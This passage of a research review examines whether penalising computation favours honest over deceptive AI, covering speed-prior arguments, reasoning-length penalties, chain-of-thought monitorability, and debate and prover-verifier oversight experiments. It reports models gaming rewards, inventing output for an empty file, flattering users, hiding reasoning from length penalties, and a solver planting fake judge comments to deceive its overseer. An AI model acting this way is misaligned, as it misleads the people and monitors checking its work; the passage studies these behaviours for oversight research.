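| Program | Length in bits | Steps per task | Weight by length alone | Weight under the speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,003 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Simple deceptive | 1,000 | 100,000 | 8 | 0.64 |
| Fast deceptive | 1,005 | 1,010 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

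The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, so it ranks lower under any mixture of the two preferences. The simple deceptive program is shorter but slower, so its ranking depends on how much extra running time offsets one bit of length. If it were four bits shorter than the honest program instead of three, it would rank higher even under the speed prior.

Shavit expects that storing a goal usually takes less computation than rediscovering it, because a search also has to consider wrong candidates, but calls this intuition vague and asks others to test it. Shavit's proposed training method starts with very little time per task and adds more only until the program performs well. If a deceptive program can do the task within the limit, an honest one should be able to as well, because the deceptive program has to do the same work and more.

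Shavit's honest program pursues a goal that fits the training tasks but may fail on others, so it isn't necessarily truthful or safe. The argument also leaves out a program that picks up a wrong goal early in training and then protects it. One reader objected that the comparison treats planning as a separate module that works with any goal, and that nobody knows how to train such a module.

A time limit also leaves time for deception on easy tasks. If the limit is 1,000 steps and a task needs only 200, a program has 800 left for other plans. *Deception I ain't got time for that*, another post from 2022, therefore favours penalising the average time over all tasks, so that every unnecessary step adds to the penalty. This penalty is weaker if programs can keep memory between tasks. If the simple deceptive program could store its conclusions after the first task, its 99,000 extra steps would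 average less than one per task over 100,000 tasks.

### What the minimal-circuit result proves

Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* answers Christiano's question with a conditional result. Suppose the smallest circuit that performs well on average across some set of tasks searches for a good program and then runs it. Suppose also that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive program. Then there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

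The proof combines the set of tasks into one task. Each run begins in one of the original tasks, chosen at random, and stays in it. Performing well on the combined task is then the same as performing well on average over the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. That circuit sometimes finds and runs a deceptive program.

A fast search over programs doesn't necessarily find a fast program. It may stop at whichever program is easiest to find, which is likely to be a simple one, and simple programs may be deceptive. A preference for speed in the outer training process therefore doesn't automatically carry over to a search inside the trained model.

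The proof takes the theorem's two assumptions as given. A commenter noticed that it doesn't use any property of deception or of search, so it would work for any other behaviour. The argument therefore depends on how plausible the assumptions are. As an example for the first, Hubinger gives tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data", for which people already use machine learning because they know of nothing better.

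Another commenter doubted that the best circuit would search, since it could store the search's results instead. This works for a few tasks, but the circuit grows with each one. If every stored solution took 1,000 gates, a million tasks would take a billion gates, and a general learning procedure of ten million gates would be much smaller. The commenter accepted that a table of stored solutions couldn't cover unlimited tasks, but still expected good direct heuristics to beat a search.

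A later comment on *Open question* accepts Hubinger's counterexample and suggests a way around it. If developers found a safe search method that was as good as the unsafe ones, people judging a model's predictions could prefer those made with the safe method. This would also favour models that use the safe method internally. Nobody knows whether such a method exists. Hubinger concluded that penalising computation might be part of a solution but couldn't be all of it.

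The claim that speed favours honest goals is therefore supported only by arguments and one conditional theorem. The experiments described below measure what models answer and write, so they don't test the claim directly.

### What a true answer costs

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews a proposal for training a reporter, a program that answers questions about what another model knows. An honest reporter translates the model's knowledge into words, while a dishonest one reports what a human would believe. A penalty on computation might favour the honest reporter, because it can look up what the model has already worked out, while the dishonest one has to reproduce a person's reasoning for every question. But if the model represents the world very differently from people, the translation rules could be extremely long, and a penalty that also counts the program's length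 might then favour the dishonest reporter.

This comparison leaves out cruder forms of dishonesty. Agreeing with whatever the user suggests takes less computation than either translating the model's knowledge or imitating a person. Giving a true answer can also require a long search, for example to find the interval that contains a hidden divisor, whereas a false denial takes one word.

A very strong preference for speed can also produce a program that only looks up memorised answers, which is quick and correct on the training questions but fails on new ones. Shavit quotes a similar warning from Hubinger, based on experiments with networks of different sizes. Networks just large enough to fit their training data perfectly tend to do especially badly on new data, and a strict penalty on size would select these networks.

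### Length penalties and token budgets

The computation that developers penalise in practice is mostly written reasoning. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and developers measure the chain's length in tokens (words or parts of words). *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training models to write less.

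One comes from the developers of the Kimi models. The model answers each training question several times, and a correct response of n tokens earns

reward = 1 + β × (0.5 − (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)),

where n_min and n_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses to that question, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If three correct responses have 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, the terms in brackets are 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5. For correct responses, this is a compute penalty λ of β/(n_max − n_min) per token. A wrong response earns no bonus for being short but still loses reward if it is in the longer half of the range.

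A second method, ThinkPrune, cuts every response off at a fixed number of tokens and rewards it only if the correct answer has appeared by then. A fixed limit puts no pressure on responses that already fit within it. The third, L1, tells the model how many tokens to use and penalises any difference from that target, so it can also penalise a response for being too short.

All three methods count only tokens, so deceptive planning that needs no extra tokens adds nothing to the count. The speed prior is very different because it counts every computational step.

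Models can also learn to avoid the penalty on computation. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) deals with training that gives a model a higher reward for answering without a separate chain of thought. Some models still reason at length, but in a form that the reward system counts as not thinking. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which a penalty on the number of words led models to reason in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words.

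Strict budgets can make answers less accurate. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a penalty on reasoning beyond 512 tokens roughly halved its length but reduced accuracy on pairs of test decisions to 52.9%. Without a penalty, accuracy was 61.7%, but the reasoning was 40% longer, and about a third of it was unfinished at the limit of 4,096 tokens. The chosen budget of 3,072 tokens left about a tenth unfinished.

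Developers also let users choose how much a trained model reasons. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) studies this choice for AI agents, citing the effort setting for Anthropic's Claude models.

### Honesty, flattery and shortcuts in experiments

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that longer reasoning made models choose honesty more often. They gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. For example, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The models chose between the honest and dishonest options either immediately or after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

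The main tests used six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families. When the models answered immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest when it reasoned, but whether it used low, medium or high effort made almost no difference.

Yuan and colleagues think longer reasoning leads models to choose honestly more often because it gives them more opportunities to move away from an unstable dishonest choice, so better arguments may not be the main reason. Dishonest choices flipped more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the question, sampled a new response or added random noise inside the network. In people, by contrast, time pressure tends to increase honesty. The experiment measured which option a model recommends, so it doesn't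 show that longer reasoning makes factual statements more truthful.

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested six models on about 3,000 questions with correct answers and about 3,000 matters of opinion. They added a hint favouring a particular answer, either from the user or from an authority such as a Stanford professor. The table shows how often a model that had answered a factual question correctly without a hint switched to the wrong answer when given a hint from an authority.

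| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16% | 25% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models but increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When models adopted the suggested answer, they sometimes supported it with wrong calculations or invented facts.

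Feng and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, so their results don't show what happens when reasoning gets longer. In models that handle images as well as text, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found only a weak correlation between reasoning length and sycophancy, positive in some models and conditions and negative in others. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that training models to reason more briefly didn't make them more sycophantic.

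Models that exploit shortcuts provide clearer evidence that dishonesty can take less work. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and programming tasks with deliberate loopholes in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*. One loophole put the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. To detect cheating, the researchers cut off a model's reasoning at different points and made it answer. A model that had copied the answer could often earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning, while one that solved the problem needed nearly all of it.

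The total length of the reasoning didn't reveal the cheating, because models often wrote a plausible solution around the copied answer. A length penalty could remove this unnecessary text and leave the shortcut in place. In one programming test, any solution that contained the word "else" earned full reward. The smallest model learned to exploit this without writing any reasoning, so a penalty on reasoning wouldn't have lowered its reward.

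More reasoning can also help a model find a shortcut. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user doesn't want. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the scoring program checks only the format. Some models invented a summary for the empty file.

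All six models that the team tested at different effort levels took such shortcuts more often with high effort than with low effort. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, high effort was 16,000 tokens and low effort was 2,480. The difference was small, and the error bars overlapped for three of the six models. Every model also took fewer shortcuts with more effort in at least one setting. The Claude models took shortcuts at least as often with no reasoning as with high effort, so they took the fewest with low effort.

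Training had a larger effect than effort. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning increased the rate of shortcuts by 32% to 170%. This training changes much more than the length of the reasoning, so length may not have caused the increase. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports a test in which models earned a fake reward for using the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned first learned to exploit the reward sooner than models that didn't, but eventually both exploited it almost all the time.

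Some reasoning usually helps a model resist a misleading hint, but letting it reason at length can help it find a loophole, so these experiments don't support a general rule that either shorter or longer reasoning makes answers more honest. Predicting the effect of a compute penalty would require knowing how many tokens a model needs for its best lie and for its best honest answer to the same question, and none of the experiments measured this.

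### Whether shorter reasoning still explains the answer

Long reasoning can be a poor guide to a model's decision. Yuan and colleagues removed the stated decision from a Gemma model's reasoning and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict what the Gemma model would recommend. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when the Gemma model chose honesty, but only 53% of the time, close to chance, when it chose deception. The reasoning averaged nearly 1,000 words and often read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

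Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured what happens to this kind of predictability when training makes reasoning shorter. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with each of the three length methods. They then tested each L1 model with three different token budgets in the prompt, which made 15 settings in all. Other models then read an answer and tried to predict what the same model would say about a similar case, first without its reasoning and then with it. The score is the share of errors that the reasoning removes:

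(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, for example, the score is 30%.

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. With L1, Olmo3-7B wrote about 70% less, and its score fell from 38.4% to around 21%. But the Kimi method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%. ThinkPrune shortened the same model's reasoning by 42% without lowering its score.

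The losses occurred mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. If a model gives its most common answer only 60% of the time, no explanation can make predictions of its answers correct more than 60% of the time. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for only 1% of the others. After L1 training, with a medium budget in the prompt, it predicted diabetes for 91% of patients with a diabetic level, about half of those with a prediabetic level and a quarter of those with a normal one. It still named glucose as the main factor in its reasoning, but its answers followed glucose less reliably, and the score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

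The researchers also tested whether another model could tell from the reasoning that a hint had changed an answer. When the hint was the user's own opinion, detection hardly declined even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter, since the reasoning can mention that opinion in one sentence. Misleading hints in medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain answer, were harder to detect after heavy shortening. With L1 and a budget of 512 tokens, the detection score of Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Among Qwen3-8B's answers that followed the hint, the share whose reasoning seemed to ignore it rose from 6% to 40%.

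The amount of shortening mattered more than the final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token budget wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet its detection score was 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. A developer who relies on written reasoning to spot outside influence should therefore compare each trained model with its original version, because no fixed number of tokens is safe for every model.

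## Experiments on stronger and longer-thinking debaters

Giving both debaters more computation makes verdicts more reliable only if the honest side gains more from it than the dishonest side. In experiments where the debaters can read a story and the judge can't, the honest side usually gains more. Where the judge sees the whole problem, recent results are mixed, and extra effort by the critic often changes little. None of the experiments described here deliberately used a flaw that took a lot of computation to find, so they provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments.

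### Measuring who gains

Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. When one copy of a model argues for the right answer and another for the wrong one, judge accuracy equals the honest win rate, which is the share of debates that the honest debater wins.

To compare gains, researchers can rate honest and dishonest play separately. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did this with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If E_H is the honest debater's rating and E_D the dishonest one's, then

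honest win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_D − E_H)/400)).

When both sides get the same extra computation, the relative gain is

(rise in E_H) − (rise in E_D).

Suppose each debater writes 16 arguments and uses the most persuasive, a method called best-of-16. If this raises the honest debater's rating by 150 points and the dishonest debater's by 50, the relative gain is 100 points, and an honest debater that used to win half its debates now wins 64%. If both ratings rise by 150, the arguments are more persuasive but the verdicts are no more accurate.

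A judge may also know the answer already, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* accounts for what judges believed before the debate.

Many studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong metric for this comparison. Its own measure is equivalent to judge accuracy when two debaters argue simultaneously, but not in consultancy. Whichever measure is used, changes within debate are more informative about who gains from computation than comparisons with consultancy.

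### Image debates in 2018

The OpenAI team that proposed debate also tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The debaters saw a digit that the judge, a small neural network, could not see. Each debater claimed that the image showed a certain digit, and they took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time until the judge had four or six. The judge then chose the claim that fitted the pixels better. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, but the one making the false claim could pick misleading pixels.

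A search program played both sides and simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. The liar had more attempts because the program played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if the liar won any of these games. In an easier version, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won whenever the judge picked a wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest win rate, liar uncommitted | Honest win rate, liar committed |
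|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit raised the honest debater's win rate by 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. Cross-examination relies on the same effect.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels, so a 5 could pass for an 8 because the honest debater couldn't show the dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke. More search would not have removed this limit.

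The team reported results for only one search budget. The honest side had a clear advantage at that budget, but the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would grow with more search.

### Debates about hidden stories

Most early language-model experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts such as science-fiction stories. The debaters read the full text, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted.

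Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hired members of a university debate team to argue before human judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. They were also more accurate in debates between these people than in debates between GPT-4 debaters, which were less skilled, but in consultancy they were less accurate with the people. So skill seems to have helped honest debaters more than dishonest ones, but only when they had an opponent. Because the comparison was between people and a model, it doesn't isolate the effect of computation.

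Khan and colleagues varied computation more directly. They built 20 debaters from four language models, using best-of-N sampling and having another model criticise drafts that the debater then revised. Every debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and a program marked which quotations appeared in the story.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
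| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

These figures are for the most persuasive debaters, which used best-of-16 sampling. In a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters, so the relative gain was positive. In consultancy, best-of-N sampling made wrong answers relatively more persuasive, and accuracy fell.

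The choice of language model affected persuasiveness more than sampling did, so the trend is not due to inference compute alone. Khan and colleagues also note that their models were trained in ways that favour honesty, which may have put the dishonest debaters at a disadvantage.

Human judges chose wrongly most often because the honest debater argued weakly, usually by quoting the wrong passages. The evidence was in the story, so a more careful search could have found it.

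In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) replaced sampling with training, using a form of direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred one of two responses. The debaters again argued over QuALITY questions about a story hidden from the judge, and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The judge's verdicts were more accurate with debaters that won more often against other versions of themselves.

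Julian Michael explained in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in an earlier study believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. The team therefore trained a judge whose stated confidence matched how often it was right. Even with this judge, debate was the only method in which stronger debaters made verdicts significantly more accurate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also studies debaters selected for persuasiveness on QuALITY, where the judge cannot see the text.

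### When the judge can see the problem

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether these results extend to other tasks. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were equally strong or weaker.

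Debate helped most judges when an article was hidden from them. On text questions without a hidden article, it helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, and lowered the accuracy of Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself.

The team then rated five debaters of different strengths. All five did better when arguing for the correct answer. On questions with a hidden article, this advantage seemed to grow slightly as debaters became more persuasive, but the other text questions showed no clear trend. Best-of-4 sampling seemed to raise the debaters' ratings without significantly improving the judge's accuracy, which suggests both sides gained about equally. Using three rounds instead of one also made no significant difference.

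In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) systematically varied the strength of debaters and judges in a similar set-up. They warn that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's errors. Both debaters could then use extra computation to support the dishonest answer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used harder tasks: 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One model proposed a solution, and a copy of that model could agree or disagree as the critic. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The table gives the change from consultancy to debate in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

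| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes were not significant. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points.

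In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism. If this pattern holds beyond five pairings, extra computation for the critic helps only when it lets the critic spot errors that the judge would miss.

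The successful debates mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many right solutions as before. So honest criticism gained more influence than false criticism did. However, these critics were free to agree and were not trained to win, so they had little reason to bluff.

Judges differ even on the same kind of task. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

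### Training a solver against a critic

In their 2026 study, discussed earlier for its bluffing critics, Kenton and colleagues trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to critique solutions. The weaker judge could see each problem but did not change during training, and the solver soon became better than the judge at such problems.

Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge, for example by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. A solver rewarded according to the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that solver and the one trained without a critic.

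The critic earned its reward when the solver lost, so it was the honest debater when the solution was wrong and the dishonest one when the solution was right. As training made both roles stronger, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed roughly stable, whereas it fell steadily without a critic. This suggests a relative gain near zero, which was still enough to prevent that decline.

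The critic won almost every debate that had no word limit, so the dishonest side gained more whenever the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this unless developers restrict the players.

A third round, in which the solver answered the critic, gave no advantage with the normal judge. It did help when the team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Accuracy then rose nearly to the level the normal judge reached without the extra round.

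The researchers also instructed some solvers to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. But solvers without a critic also abandoned the instruction, and some later learned to deceive the judge. Apparently honesty was easier at first, and deception became worthwhile later in training.

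When the critic's reward depended on its own verdict about a solution, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but when its reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from. In either case, honest debate required more training than the critic needed to recognise a correct answer.

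### More samples and more rounds

The research group Arcadia Alignment varied each side's computation separately in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the combinations. From this pool, the researchers could calculate what would happen if the proposer picked the best of n solutions and the critic picked the best of m critiques, for many values of n and m.

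The experiment used 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. When the proposer optimised its answers against the judge without a critic, accuracy fell in programming and Lean because the judge preferred some wrong answers. Adding a critic counteracted this. Using the best of ten critiques instead of one made almost no difference to accuracy on average, but with so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

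A rebuttal helped in programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy in Lean. The team also gave the proposer enough extra thinking tokens to match the longest debate in length. Debate still did better in programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more in Lean, where a developer with a limited budget would have done better to use it on solving the problem.

The average combines very different results across questions. On five of the ten programming questions, the best-of-10 critic did better because it more often found an input on which the program failed. These searches were at the limit of the critic's ability. On another question, even the best critic couldn't find such an input, and optimising the critic lowered accuracy.

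One of the published critiques shows that this optimisation selects for persuasion. The problem asks how many random moves it takes on average to visit every point of a network. The proposer's formula gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours. A weak critique also gave 6 and so found no error, and the judge put the chance that the proposer was right at 59%. A stronger critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first neighbour, one to return, and on average three more to reach the other. The stronger critique was therefore right to reject the formula, but its own figure was also wrong.

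In a follow-up comment on the post, one researcher reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy considerably. Searching the same number of critiques for the single most damaging one brought little further benefit, except in programming debates with rebuttals. So critics may benefit from more computation mainly because it makes the judge's score less noisy.

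The team turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. The critic therefore had to search for flaws in front of the judge, and it often raised several false objections before a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust it. Private reasoning might help an honest critic considerably, but this experiment did not measure how much.

More rounds can also favour one side for reasons unrelated to truth. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), debaters argue about whether to believe a supplied text or what a model learned in training. The researchers had altered some of the texts to make them misleading. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy.

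| Rounds | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 57.3% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 45.7% |
| 5 | 96.0% | 45.3% |

Longer debates led the judge to trust the text more, whether or not it was accurate, so a test with only unaltered texts would have suggested that extra rounds help the honest side. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from rebuttals either, and a single critique provided most of the gain.

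### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. The task was QuALITY again, but both debaters could read the passage. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct. At the end, a stronger model stood in for the human judge. It checked the last subclaim several times, and the majority result decided.

The rewards differed from those in the theory. For each subclaim, the estimator's reward was

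−(y − p)²,

where p is its estimate and y is 1 if the stronger model considers the subclaim true and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 50% always gives −0.25. The prover earned rewards for exposing bad estimates and for arguments that led to correct answers. The original protocol gives the estimator no truth labels for individual subclaims, so Guan and Hou's estimator had more help.

Most of the training used a model with one billion parameters for each role. After up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy was still around 60%. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a published debate from the three-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and every estimate was close to 50%.

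Guan and Hou think these failures reinforced each other. Incoherent subclaims led to unreliable labels, which made it hard for the estimator to learn, and its poor estimates gave the prover little useful feedback. They call this a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through gradient-based training, and consider it structural rather than a matter of scale.

Guan and Hou showed that small models failed to learn the game even with extra supervision, but they did not test the game's protection against obfuscation. Their debates were shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The prover also barely changed, so the experiment couldn't show whether a capable prover would exploit the estimator. Much larger models might write coherent subclaims, and training the largest version for just 120 rounds took four days.

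### When a refutation is expensive to find

In the hidden-story debates, the refutation is usually a sentence that both debaters have read. Khan and colleagues' stories are only about 7,000 tokens long, and the judge can trust a verified quotation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such evidence, a liar could invent a different story. The honest side gains from more samples because most questions have a good quotation, which the debater may find on another attempt.

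More samples help much less when each one is very unlikely to find the flaw. The table shows the chance that at least one of 16 independent samples finds it.

| Chance with one sample | Chance with 16 samples |
|---|---|
| 90% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% |

Sixteen samples help a lot when the flaw is only just findable, as in the five programming questions, but barely help when it is one leaf among a million. A liar in the primality debate doesn't need extra samples, since it can keep denying that an interval contains a divisor. Even a strong trend on reading tasks therefore can't be extrapolated to obfuscated arguments.

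These experiments also have judges read the whole debate instead of following one disputed subclaim down to a step they can check. Anthropic (2023) chose this format for its own early training experiments because it expected the format to be less brittle, but warned that some questions could take a very large amount of resources to resolve this way.

A direct test would vary how much computation it takes to find a flaw while keeping the flaw easy to confirm. Researchers could use programs with planted bugs that fail on one input in 100, one in 10,000 or one in a million, mixed with correct programs of the same length. A separate system would plant the bugs, so neither debater would know where they are. Once a critic names a failing input, the judge only has to run the program on it.

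The researchers would then give the defender and the critic 1, 4, 16 or 64 samples each, in every combination, and repeat the test with different amounts of private reasoning. The honest side is the critic when the program has a bug and the defender when it doesn't, so the researchers need to report results for the two cases separately. The main measurement would be the amount of computation the honest side needs to win 90% of its debates, divided by the amount its opponent uses.

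If the critic can only try random inputs, it needs about 230 for a 90% chance of finding a bug that affects one input in 100, and about 2.3 million if the bug affects one in a million. A defender needs the same amount of computation to call either program correct. The honest critic's overhead should therefore rise steeply as bugs become rarer in ordinary debate, but not in prover-estimator debate, provided that training can find the estimator the theory guarantees and the prover knows no more than the estimator about where the bug is.

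Guan and Hou propose running a similar stress test, with deep debates, hidden flaws and unequal checking effort, once training works reliably on simpler tasks. Arcadia's method would already allow a version without training. Its full set of samples cost about $500 per question, but nearly all the model calls were for rebuttals. Without rebuttals, 50 solutions with 50 critiques each require 2,550 calls instead of 52,550, and the same samples can be reused to estimate the result for every smaller budget.

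## Measured costs of finding errors in model outputs

An honest debater that opposes a false answer has to find out what is wrong with it. Critics and verifiers are models that look for errors in another model's work without a full debate, so experiments with them measure more directly how much computation refutation takes.

### Recognising an error and explaining it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is wrong without being able to say why. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared three abilities of the same model:

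1. Generation: the model writes one answer.
2. Discrimination: it writes two answers and picks the one it considers less likely to contain a flaw.
3. Critique: it writes two answers and criticises each, and a person picks the answer with the less serious valid criticism.

Suppose single answers are right 60% of the time, answers picked by discrimination 75%, and answers picked by critique 70%. The gap of 5 percentage points between discrimination and critique measures how much the model can recognise but not explain.

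Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and a logic puzzle, and a negative gap for adding six-digit numbers and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap was about the same in small and large models. But a model could also recognise a poor summary by its style, without noticing any particular error.

Those models are long out of date, but critics in 2026 still have trouble with explanations. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 265 real code changes that had each accidentally introduced a security flaw. A model got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. In 68% of the misses, the model reported the wrong problem in a file that contained the flaw. In one case, a change to curl left a pointer into memory that the program later frees. Four models described a memory leak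 instead, and the three GPT models described a logic error.

A critic that correctly calls code unsafe but names a fault that isn't there could lose a debate, because the judge would check for that fault and not find it.

### Training a small verifier against a liar

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a verifier on deliberately misleading solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, a small verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds. A larger model, the prover, then learned two roles. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role.

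Training made the verifier harder to fool. When the verifier's pretraining had used a thousandth of the prover's computation, some attacks still succeeded until the fourth round. When it had used a hundredth, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps in any round after the initial one. Learning to lie convincingly therefore took more computation after the verifier was trained, although Kirchner and colleagues tried only a few kinds of attack.

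Training went similarly well with verifiers between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by pretraining computation, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself.

A small verifier also takes little computation to run. If training data grows in proportion to model size, a model pretrained with a thousandth of the computation needs roughly a thirtieth as much computation per word to run.

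People checked some of the solutions, with up to 45 seconds for each. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get answers right, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds, and ended up about as easy to judge as the original model's. The helpful prover also became substantially more accurate, but it remained less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

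One proposal for avoiding this loss of accuracy is to let the model reason however it likes and then write a separate solution for the checker. The honest side would then need extra computation.

The same training made the sneaky prover's errors subtler. People caught fewer of them in later rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed.

### Checking the criticism

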